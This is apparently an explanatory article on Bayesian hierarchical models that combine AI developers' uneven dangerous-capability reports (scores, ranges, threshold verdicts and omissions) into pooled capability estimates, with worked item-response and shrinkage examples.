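# Bayesian models that pool AI developers' uneven capability reports into one estimate

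## What developers publish and what a pooled model infers from it

AI developers test their most capable models for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They report the results unevenly. One company publishes a score, another a range, and a third only whether the model has reached some level of danger. Occasionally a company publishes nothing. A hierarchical latent-capability model is a statistical method for combining these reports. It treats every report, including a missing one, as evidence about an ability that nobody can observe directly, and estimates that ability for all the developers together, with an explicit margin of uncertainty.

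### Tests, cards and thresholds

The tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they aim to determine whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, for example by helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some are exams with an answer key. In others, experts work through an attack scenario with the model and rate how much it helped them.

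A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document in which a developer publishes such results, usually when it releases the model. System cards vary widely in length. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has eight pages, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200.

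Many cards also compare the model with a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has defined in advance as dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless someone takes measures to reduce that risk. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish given only a high-level goal. A test score doesn't automatically show whether a model meets a definition like that, which causes much of the difficulty in combining reports.

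### Four forms of report

A score is the simplest kind of result to work with. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 got 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam about troubleshooting laboratory protocols, against a human baseline of 22%. The model card does not give the number of questions or a margin of error. With 50 questions, chance alone would typically move such a score by about 7 percentage points, and with 500 by about 2. An earlier model, Grok 4, got 55%, and a reader of the card can't tell whether the one-point drop reflects a real difference in capability.

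Anthropic's card reports some results as ranges. Working with Dyno Therapeutics, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a set of RNA sequences with measured values and asked it to predict the values of unseen sequences, a task that 57 skilled people had also attempted. Anthropic writes that the model scored higher than the 90th-percentile human. The card doesn't give the score as a number, though a chart plots the separate runs. The card's summary of another test, on AI-run influence campaigns, is even less precise: the model scored "within the range" that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic counts that result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (strong models all score near the top) and its targets were simulated people.

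OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the verdict that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A verdict shows which side of a threshold a model is on, but not how far it is from that threshold. Developers also do not always explain how they reached their verdicts. OpenAI judged its earlier model o3 to be below its high-risk threshold in biology, although o3 matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests in OpenAI's report. According to the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the report does not explain why those results support the verdict.

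When a developer omits a report, there is usually no document to cite. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report and still had not published one when Fortune (2025) covered the omission on April 9. Google later published a verdict that the model lacked dangerous capabilities in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domain, so its reporting on the same model changed from an omission to a verdict within months. By November 2025 the company was issuing a separate document on its thresholds, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

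Occasionally a developer announces an omission and gives the reason. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the highest human baselines on many of them. The gap therefore suggests strength, not weakness. Anthropic's card also has exact virology scores and a threshold verdict, so one card can contain all four forms, and the form is a property of the individual report rather than the developer.

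Part of this unevenness comes from the lack of a common format. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. STREAM is a six-part checklist of what a report should disclose: the threat the test is relevant to, how the test works and how graders score it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, the baseline for comparison, and how the results were interpreted. Outsiders can also use it to grade a report.

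A statistician would otherwise have to guess several items on the list. The number of questions and the number of runs determine how noisy a score is. The exact model version and the safeguards active during the test show whether refusals could have lowered the score. STREAM also asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, which is close to asking for the scores at which their verdicts change. xAI's virology entry lacks the question count and any measure of uncertainty.

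The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could comply fully while describing a poor test. Full compliance would also leave gaps, because McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out details that could help malicious users. They suggest that developers show those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

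### Latent capability, prior and posterior

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is an inference about capability rather than a direct measurement of it, and that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of how the two relate. Anthropic's card contains an example. When the company updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and it is probably right, but a table of raw scores would show Mythos 5 overtaking Opus 5.

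Latent capability, written θ, is a model's unobserved ability in one domain, which an analyst infers from what developers report about it. In an invented example, four labs, A, B, C and D, each have one model, and the domain has one test of 50 questions. Lab A reports 31 of 50 correct. Lab B reports a score "between 50% and 70%". Lab C reports that its model is "below the threshold", and lab D reports nothing.

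Capability has no natural unit, so the analyst has to choose a scale. Here the test has difficulty 0, which is the capability at which the expected score is 50%, and slope 1, which sets how fast the expected score rises around that point. A model with capability 1 has an expected score of 73%, and one with capability −1 has an expected score of 27%. The danger threshold is a capability of 1.

Before reading any reports, the analyst chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution for each lab's capability. In the example, the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so every lab starts with about a 16% chance of being above the threshold. The posterior is the distribution after it has been updated using the reports.

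To infer capability from a report, the analyst uses a measurement model, which gives the probability of the report at each possible level of capability. Lab A reported 31 correct answers. The probability of exactly that score is 2.7% at capability 0, about 12% at 0.5, 2.7% at 1, and less than two in a million at 2. The analyst multiplies these probabilities by the prior and rescales the results so that they total one, which gives the posterior.

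A score of 31 correct answers barely helps to decide between levels 0 and 1. A model at either level would produce that score equally often, so the odds between the two stay roughly where the prior put them. The score does shift a lot of probability to the values in between. *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of the textbook *Integrated Inferences*, explains that inferences generally depend on how consistent the evidence is with a hypothesis, how unique it is to that hypothesis, and what one knew beforehand. A report that a developer would have issued at any level of capability therefore carries no information about that level, even if it looks official.

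So far the prior's mean has been fixed at 0, so nothing that lab A publishes can change the estimate for lab D. If the analyst instead has to learn the mean from all the labs at once, lab A's score is evidence about where labs of this kind tend to be, and so weak evidence about lab D. In this approach, called partial pooling, the analyst estimates each lab separately but pulls the estimates towards a common mean, more strongly where data are thin. A model with layers like this, individual labs below and a common distribution above, is called hierarchical.

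Pooling is much older than AI testing. Defense analysts have used it to combine failure data from related vehicles, and IDA's *Improving Reliability Estimates* works through a case with four vehicles and three phases of testing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, applies pooling to AI models. It moves each capability estimate towards the average of the models that first had a price in the same month, and it moves the least precise estimates furthest.

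### The joint model as a product

Developers release new models every few months, so the quantity of interest is a capability trajectory, the path of latent capability over time. The joint model puts all the trajectories and all the reports into a single expression:

p(θ, φ | reports) ∝ p(φ) × p(θ | φ) × ∏ᵣ p(yᵣ | θᵣ, φ)

The left side is the posterior. θ stands for the trajectories of all the developers, and φ for everything else the analyst does not know, such as the difficulty of each test or the point at which a company changes its verdict. On the right side, p(φ) is the prior for those other unknowns, and p(θ | φ) is the distribution of the trajectories before any reports. The last part multiplies one measurement term for each report, where yᵣ is report number r and θᵣ is the capability on the relevant date of the AI model that the report describes. The sign ∝ means "proportional to",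 because the result still needs rescaling to add up to one.

The form of a report determines which measurement term the model uses for it. The example has one date and a test with known properties, so the model has only four priors and four measurement terms.

| Form | What the lab publishes | What the measurement term gives the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A: 31 of 50 correct | exactly 31 correct answers |
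| Range | B: "between 50% and 70%" | any result from 25 to 35 correct answers |
| Verdict | C: "below the threshold" | the lab reaching that verdict |
| Omission | D: nothing | the lab publishing nothing |

The pooled model includes a term for Lab D only because the analyst expected a report from it. The model accounts for omissions using a list of the results that could have appeared for each test and AI model. The analyst has to use judgment to draw up that list, and the pooled model doesn't count a result as missing if the analyst didn't think to include it.

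Multiplying the terms also assumes that the reports are independent given capability and the other unknowns. This is often false for real system cards. Suppose lab A had also announced that its model was below the threshold, and had based that verdict on its 31 correct answers. The verdict would add no information, and giving it a separate term would count the same evidence twice. Shared testing conditions cause a similar problem. Jo and Wilson point out that the errors of AI models shift systematically with question wording, sampling settings and surrounding context, whereas the standard theories treat errors as random noise. An analyst can correct some of this by letting related reports share an error term, though this adds unknowns to φ.

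Some reports are hard to interpret without a joint model. xAI writes that Grok 4.20 does not exceed the current frontier on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and therefore believes that it does not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. What this implies about Grok's capability depends on how capable other developers' models were in April 2026. A year later, the same statement could be true of a much stronger model.

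### What is lost by keeping only the numbers

A simpler method is to use only the published scores, which in the example leaves only lab A's. This discards lab B's range, even though expected scores between 50% and 70% correspond to capabilities between 0 and 0.85, a band to which the prior gave only a 30% chance. Luck on the 50 questions makes the limits of that band less exact, but the range is still evidence against most of the prior distribution. The method also discards lab C's verdict. Taken at face value, that verdict rules out only the top 16% of the prior, but those high capabilities are the ones the exercise is about.

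A developer's verdict can also contain information that its test scores don't. Mythos 5.1 did well on Anthropic's automated biology tests. It beat the 75th-percentile human on RNA design and prediction, and it beat a specialized protein model at predicting which virus shells would assemble. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns replacing scarce experts. It based this largely on reports from people who had worked with the model and found few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. An analyst with the scores alone would probably have placed the model higher than Anthropic did. The experts may or may not have been right, but their judgment is evidence that an estimate based only on scores would leave out.

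Then there is the question of who ends up in the data. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026)

 relies entirely on published scores, and organizations that issue no technical reports are therefore underrepresented or absent from it, whatever their actual capability. If the decision to publish had nothing to do with the results, this would only make the data thinner. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Suppose lab A printed its exact score because 62% was comfortably short of the 73% expected at the threshold, and lab D kept quiet because its own score was close to it. The average of the published numbers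 would then be too low, and collecting more numbers of the same kind would not correct it.

The simpler course is still defensible. An analyst can check the question count and curve behind a score's term against data, but the terms for verdicts and omissions rest on assumptions about how companies behave. If the analyst assumes that an omission hides alarming results when the lab was only late with its paperwork, the model will raise that lab's estimate without good reason. Ranges seem worth keeping in almost every case, since they need hardly any assumptions beyond those for scores. Verdicts are worth keeping if the analyst accounts for uncertainty about exactly where the company draws its line. Omissions are the most likely to distort the estimate, so a cautious analyst would let them move it only a little unless the developer has explained them.

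Searches up to December 2026 found no published model that combines all four forms for AI developers' reports, though the parts exist separately. The closest working system is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It became a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and uses only benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends the approach to four kinds of skill, also using only scores. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and repeated runs gave different answers until its makers added assumptions about which test-takers should outrank which. On the funding site Manifund, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova proposed a hierarchical Bayesian model of answers to individual benchmark questions, but the project's page has no results.

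The method closest in structure comes from outside AI. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (Ahmad, 2026) estimates the capability of software organizations from operational data and from surveys that persistently run high or low. It includes tests with missing observations, some of them missing for informative reasons. Under reference conditions, the method's typical error was 0.126, compared with 0.145 for a well-tuned moving average, and its 90% intervals contained the true value 90.3% of the time. However, Ahmad simulated the organizations, so the estimates could be checked against true values, which are never available for an AI developer.

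## The capability trajectory shared across models and developers

In the joint expression, the term p(θ | φ) describes how the analyst expects capability to change over time before reading any reports. It has more influence when a lab publishes less. Scores reported every two months mostly determine a lab's estimated trajectory, but if a lab issues only one verdict a year, the estimate for the months in between comes almost entirely from this term.

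The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use a shared capability trajectory. Epoch AI gives every AI model the same flat prior, ignores release dates and developers, and fits trend lines only after it has estimated the models' capabilities. This works because it includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Few dangerous-capability domains have that many usable scores for one model, so a Bayesian model that pools developers' reports also has to use release dates and developers.

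### Three structures

Let θᵢ(t) be the capability of lab i's best model at time t, in years. We use the best model because labs also sell smaller, less capable ones. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and, twelve days later, GPT-5.4 Nano. Epoch AI scores them at 158.6 and 146.3 on its index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Putting both models on one trajectory would make it look as if OpenAI had lost most of a year's progress between the two releases.

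The simplest structure is a single industry curve f, which each lab follows with its own lag ℓᵢ:

θᵢ(t) = f(t − ℓᵢ)

If f is a straight line with slope b, lab i is always bℓᵢ below a lab with no lag. Each lab adds only one unknown, its lag, so even a single score from lab D would be enough to estimate its whole trajectory. This assumes that lags stay fixed, but Google's did not. Gemini 3 Pro set the index's record in November 2025. By June 2026, Google's best model was almost 8 points behind the leader, at a level OpenAI had passed six months earlier. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February.

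Lags also differ between domains. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the top open-weight model lags by six to seven months on a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other describes a single model, but an analyst who used the general lag for a cybersecurity estimate would probably place open-weight developers too close to the frontier.

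A more flexible structure gives each lab its own line and draws the slopes from a common distribution:

θᵢ(t) = aᵢ + bᵢt, with bᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

μ is the average slope across labs, and τ is how much the slopes differ between labs. The starting levels aᵢ have their own shared distribution. Labs can now overtake each other, though each still improves at a constant rate.

Statisticians call this a random-intercept, random-slope model. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted one to more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, using model size in place of time. To measure how well a single slope represents all the separate ones, they divided the squared average slope by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes. The result was 0.53 for raw benchmark scores and 0.97 for the general ability underlying them. The slopes looked far more alike on the latent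 ability scale, which is a good reason to put the common distribution there. But the 0.97 may not carry over to competing labs, because the study measured growth with size rather than over time, and many of the leaderboard's entries are variants of a few base models.

The last structure drops the straight line. Capability takes a random step from each release to the next:

θᵢ,ₖ₊₁ = θᵢ,ₖ + bᵢΔₖ + εₖ, with εₖ ~ Normal(0, σ²Δₖ)

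This is a random walk with drift. Δₖ is the time between release k and the next one, bᵢ is the drift (the expected gain per year), and εₖ is the random deviation from the expected gain. With a drift of 1.0 and σ of 0.4, a model released half a year after its predecessor has an expected gain of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and about a 4% chance of being less capable. If the gap is only two months, that chance is about 15%, because the expected gain shrinks faster than the noise.

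The structures can also be combined by drawing each lab's drift in the random walk from the common distribution. The estimate of each lab's pace of progress then uses data from the other labs, but no lab has to follow a straight line. This combination seems the best default for developers' reports. The industry curve is more useful as a fallback for a lab with only one or two reports, which are too few to estimate a separate slope.

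### Shrinking lab A's slope

Suppose lab A's previous model got 21 of the 50 questions right, and its current model got 31 right five months later. On the test's scale, those scores correspond to capabilities of about −0.32 and 0.49, each with a standard error of about 0.29. A rise of 0.81 in five months is a slope of about 2.0 per year. The standard error of the rise is √(0.29² + 0.29²), or 0.41, and dividing that by five-twelfths of a year gives a standard error of about 1.0 for the slope.

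Suppose also that the slopes of labs in general average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Write b̂ for lab A's own estimate of its slope and s for its standard error. Multiplying the probability of b̂ by the prior for the true slope b gives

p(b | b̂) ∝ exp[−(b̂ − b)² / 2s²] × exp[−(b − μ)² / 2τ²]

After expanding both squares and dropping everything that doesn't involve b, the exponent is

−½ [ b²(1/s² + 1/τ²) − 2b(b̂/s² + μ/τ²) ]

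A normal distribution has an exponent of exactly this form, so the posterior is normal, with

mean = (b̂/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

The pooled slope is an average of the lab's own slope and the industry's, each weighted by its precision, which is one over the variance. Lab A's own estimate has precision 1/1.0² = 1, and the distribution of slopes across labs has precision 1/0.5² = 4. The pooled slope is therefore (1 × 2.0 + 4 × 1.0)/5 = 1.2, with a standard deviation of √(1/5), or about 0.45.

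Data from other labs carry four-fifths of the weight in that estimate. Before lab A published anything, the analyst would have put its slope at 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its two releases have added very little information about lab A in particular. Lab A's own data would carry more weight if they were more precise. If a longer series of releases had put the slope at 2.0 with a standard error of 0.2, the pooled slope would be 1.86. The slope makes a large practical difference, since lab A would reach the danger threshold about three months after its latest release at 2.0 per year, and about five months after it at 1.2.

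The strength of the pull depends on τ, which the analyst has to estimate along with the other parameters. With τ at 0.1, lab A's slope would shrink to 1.01, and the labs would effectively move in parallel. With τ at 2, lab A's slope would be 1.8. Four labs with a few releases each don't provide enough data to tell which value is right, so the prior on τ matters a lot, especially when one lab really does differ from the rest.

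### The measured trend

The best evidence on how fast the frontier moves comes from Epoch AI's index. Epoch fitted one line to record-setting models released before reasoning models took over and another to record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The older line rises by 6 points a year and the newer one by 14. The newer line starts in September 2024, almost 5 points above the older one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

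Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight shapes for the trajectory, including a single line, a line with one bend, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each shape to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three of four measures of capability: the index, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and a combined mathematics score. Several accelerating curves came close on each measure, so the data don't determine the growth rate precisely.

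On the fourth measure, built from an unusual set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single line with no acceleration fitted best. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. An analyst could therefore use the 14-point slope as a guess at progress in hacking, but there is much less reason to expect the same acceleration in biology tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting.

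The estimated date of the acceleration also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed a 90% speed-up in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI has acknowledged that its method looks for a single break, when real accelerations may be more gradual. This is a reason to let the drift in a pooled model change slowly over time, so that nobody has to choose the month in advance.

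### Is one dimension enough?

This approach treats each lab's capability as a single number, which is a surprisingly good approximation for general benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Part of this correlation is due to time, though. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that span a long period will correlate even if they measure separate skills. Comparisons between labs depend on the correlation among models released at about the same time, which is probably lower.

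Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that a common factor leaves unexplained. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found. The first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it resembles general capability. The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It gave positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

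The analysis had to fill in missing scores using scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are. Later models show the same kind of split. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, a reversal that a single number would hide.

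Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant factor. Developers may be improving one deep ability that lifts performance on everything, or many unrelated abilities may rise together because customers want them all and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters greatly for estimating danger. A lab's mathematics score is good evidence about its model's skill in weapons biology if there is one deep ability, but it may be poor evidence if developers pay for each ability separately, because few customers are asking for weapons biology. The Claude component slightly favors the second explanation, though Epoch acknowledges that it isn't strong evidence.

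A compromise is to split capability in domain d into a general part and a domain-specific part:

θᵢ,d = gᵢ + δᵢ,d

Hardy and colleagues tested six such arrangements on answers to individual questions. A single factor separated right from wrong answers in held-out data with an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A general factor plus an independent factor for each benchmark reached 0.95. Letting the benchmark factors correlate with each other lowered accuracy to 0.77, which suggests that the added flexibility made the model fit noise. For developers' reports, every published benchmark can help estimate the general part, while δ shrinks towards zero unless results from the domain's own tests shift it.

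### The four-axis fit

A single capability axis describes AI models much better than it describes human test-takers. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human scores to a one-axis statistical model, it ranked average people above domain experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but hard for AI, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science exams. The lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get a sensible ranking.

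In September 2026 the lab published the four-axis fit mentioned earlier. Each test-taker has four abilities and each benchmark has four positive weights, called loadings. The expected score depends on

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − D

where the a's are the benchmark's loadings and D is its difficulty. Because the terms add up, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. That is questionable for dangerous tasks. For Mythos 5.1, a sum would let the strong biology scores cancel the poor strategic judgment that experts had noticed. The lab did try a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fitting procedure never settled on an answer. An intermediate version settled only under heavy constraints and predicted worse.

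The main difficulty was sparse data. With 6% of the grid filled, the average test-taker has about six scores, which many combinations of abilities and loadings fit equally well. The lab therefore added two prior assumptions. The first is a strict ordering of human groups, in which a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second is a mild expectation that each release in a model family improves on the one before, by more if more time has passed. This is close to the random walk with drift, and a release can still be rated worse than its predecessor if its scores support that.

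The lab compared versions using leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts each score when fitted to all the others. The last column gives each version's total log predictive probability minus the final version's, so a negative number means worse prediction.

| Version | Runs | Distinct sets of axes found | Prediction relative to final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 10 | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
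| Three axes, both priors | 12 | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
| Four axes, neither prior | 12 | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 12 | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Four axes, both priors | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The human ordering by itself did not improve prediction. The gain of about 107 appeared only when the expectation that model families improve was added, which is decent evidence that this kind of model should include a drift term. The gain of 1,000 over a single axis is less relevant to AI developers than it looks, because that comparison includes the human groups and the common-sense tests on which one axis was already known to fail. Predicting a missing score from its neighbors is also easier than predicting the scores of next year's models. The lab lists fitting the model to old data and checking its forecasts as future work.

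The lab named the axes after the benchmarks that load most purely on them. Fluid Intelligence covers abstract puzzles, Agentic Capabilities covers long practical tasks, and Legacy QA covers older question-answering tests. Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning includes graduate-level science questions and tests of hazardous biology and chemistry. The best AI models were above every human group on the science axis, with probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95. On the hazardous biology test, the best model scored 87.5%, against 60.5% for specialists with doctorates. The lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. In late August 2026, the frontier was only about level with skilled generalists on the agentic axis, and on the puzzles it was probably above average people but below experts.

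Even the final version produced two solutions that describe the scores equally well, one in six of its ten runs and the other in four. Both have the same axes and the same results for frontier models, but they place the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models differently. In the four-run solution, the human groups are on average 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 higher on Fluid Intelligence. Under this solution, AI would soon pass every human group at agentic work but would still be below the average person at puzzles, and the forecast dates move by anything from a few months to years.

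A run that gets stuck in one solution mostly reflects where it started, so the number of runs that end up there is a poor guide to how plausible the solution is. A six-to-four split between runs therefore doesn't give the majority answer a 60% probability. The human groups also matter most to policy readers, because thresholds often refer to novices or experts. The positions of those reference points depend on the scores of a few groups on a handful of tests, and more data on frontier models would do little to determine them.

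### How a prior of steady improvement can hide a stall or a jump

A drift term assumes that progress continues at roughly the usual rate unless the reports show otherwise, and noisy reports may be too weak to do so. Suppose lab A releases another model after half a year that again scores 31 of 50. The measured change is zero, with a standard error of 0.41. The random walk, with a drift of 1.0 and σ of 0.4, had predicted a rise of 0.5, give or take 0.28. Combining the two with the shrinkage formula gives an estimated rise of 0.34 and only a 7% chance that the new model is no better than the last. If the new score had implied a rise of 1.5, the formula would have lowered the estimate to 0.82. For lab D, the estimate would rise by the expected 0.5 every half year, apart from anything the analyst reads into its failure to publish.

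Something similar happened on the lab's Legacy QA axis. Nobody had run the benchmarks that define it on frontier models, so the prior determined recent models' positions on that axis. The lab noticed and left the axis out of its forecasts, but such a case would be easy to miss in a larger statistical model with dozens of labs and domains.

The frontier has stalled at least once. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on its release in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's run at the top of the index as a record. Over the same period, Epoch's fitted line rises 6 points, from 3 points below GPT-4's score to almost 3 above Claude 3 Opus's. The margins of error on both scores are several points wide, so a modest rise in capability is possible, but the line alone doesn't show a pause.

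Claude Fable 5.2 may be an example of a jump. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 174 in November 2026, when the trend fitted to data from September predicted about 168. The upper end of the 90% prediction interval was also about 174, so a single model at that level is unusual but not decisive evidence of a jump. Some of the excess may come from a change in the scale, because Epoch had just revised its method and its score for GPT-6 Astra had risen from 166 to 169 since Lee's comparison.

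A single developer's pace can also change. According to Globaia, the evaluation organization METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's benchmark trend was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. A pooled model fitted to published reports would reflect such a change only after release, and would then shrink its estimate of the change towards the slopes of labs that had no comparable change.

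The analyst can loosen the prior by raising σ from 0.4 to 1.0. Lab A's flat result then gives an estimated rise of only 0.13, so the stall is visible. But the forecast for an unreported model half a year ahead then has a standard deviation of 0.71, which is larger than the expected gain. A heavier-tailed distribution for the steps is often better, since it treats most releases as ordinary but still allows a few very large or very small steps. It helps only if the reports are precise enough to reveal an unusual step, and one 50-question test every half year usually isn't.

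## How a numerical score becomes evidence about capability

How precisely a test score measures capability depends on how many questions the test has, how hard they are for the AI model, and how the testers counted correct answers. Item response theory turns those details into a probability for each possible score. Statisticians developed it for educational testing, where they often need to compare students who took different exams.

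### The logistic curve

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified framework for data-efficient evaluation of large language models*, set out the theory's basic version, which dates from work by Georg Rasch in 1960. It gives the chance of a correct answer to a question of difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability is two units above a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 88%, and at three units it is 95%. Versions from 1968 added a slope for each question and a minimum chance of success to allow for lucky guesses. All of them assume that, once ability is known, the chance of getting one question right doesn't depend on whether another was answered correctly.

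System cards usually give only a total for the whole test, so the analyst applies the same curve to the test, with difficulty D and slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − D)))

The slope partly reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If all 50 questions have difficulty 0, the expected score rises by 25 percentage points per unit of capability around the midpoint. If half have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, it rises by only about 10. The mixed test works for a wider range of models but separates two similar ones less well. Epoch AI gives two real benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the same difficulty, 145.4 on its index. A model needs about 13 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML.

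### Lab A's 31 correct answers

For lab A's test, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the logarithm of the probability of 31 correct answers out of 50 is

31θ − 50 ln(1 + e^θ) + constant

The likelihood is highest where the expected score equals the actual score, 62%. The capability at which the expected score is 62% is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. This log of the odds is called the logit, and it is the inverse of the logistic function.

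The curvature at the peak shows how precise the estimate is. It equals np(1 − p), where n is the number of questions and p the score, so here it is 50 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 11.8. The standard error is one over its square root, 0.29. The prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and the weighting formula used earlier for slopes gives a posterior with

mean = (11.8 × 0.49 + 1 × 0) / 12.8 = 0.45

standard deviation = 1/√12.8 = 0.28

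The chance that lab A is above the danger threshold falls from 16% to about 3%. The score has 92% of the weight, so the choice of prior matters much less here than it did for lab A's slope.

For a test with slope α, n questions and a proportion p answered correctly, the standard error of the capability estimate is 1/(α√(np(1 − p))). Quadrupling the number of questions or doubling the slope halves it. The error grows quickly as the score approaches 0% or 100%. On a 50-question test with a slope of 1, it is 0.47 for 45 correct answers and 1.01 for 49. A score of 98% on an easy test therefore measures capability less precisely than a score of 62% on a harder test with the same length and slope.

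The example takes the test's difficulty and slope as known. In practice, an analyst has to estimate them before using the test to score new models, a step Liao and colleagues call calibration. In a study of 70 language models and five benchmarks, they found that 3% of the questions were enough for stable estimates of capability after calibration. This kind of calibration requires the answers to individual questions, which system cards rarely include. If an analyst had to estimate the test's difficulty from other labs' totals, with a standard error of 0.3, the standard error for lab A would rise from 0.29 to 0.42. A statistical model that fixes difficulty at its best estimate leaves out that extra uncertainty.

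### Guessing, faulty questions and repeated attempts

The plain curve runs from 0% to 100%, and many tests don't. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25%. At the other end, if the answer key is wrong on some questions, even a perfect model loses marks. The analyst can add a floor c and a ceiling d:

expected score = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − D)))

Difficulty is now the capability at which the expected score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. With a floor of 25% and no faulty questions, the halfway score is 62.5%, so lab A's 62% would be almost exactly average.

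Some developers let a model try each question several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a question in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A score of 62% with five attempts then needs a success rate of only 18% per attempt. The same 31 correct answers give very different estimates depending on how lab A ran the test:

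| How lab A ran the test | Capability implied by the score | Standard error | Chance of being above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no guessing, no faulty questions | 0.49 | 0.29 | 3% |
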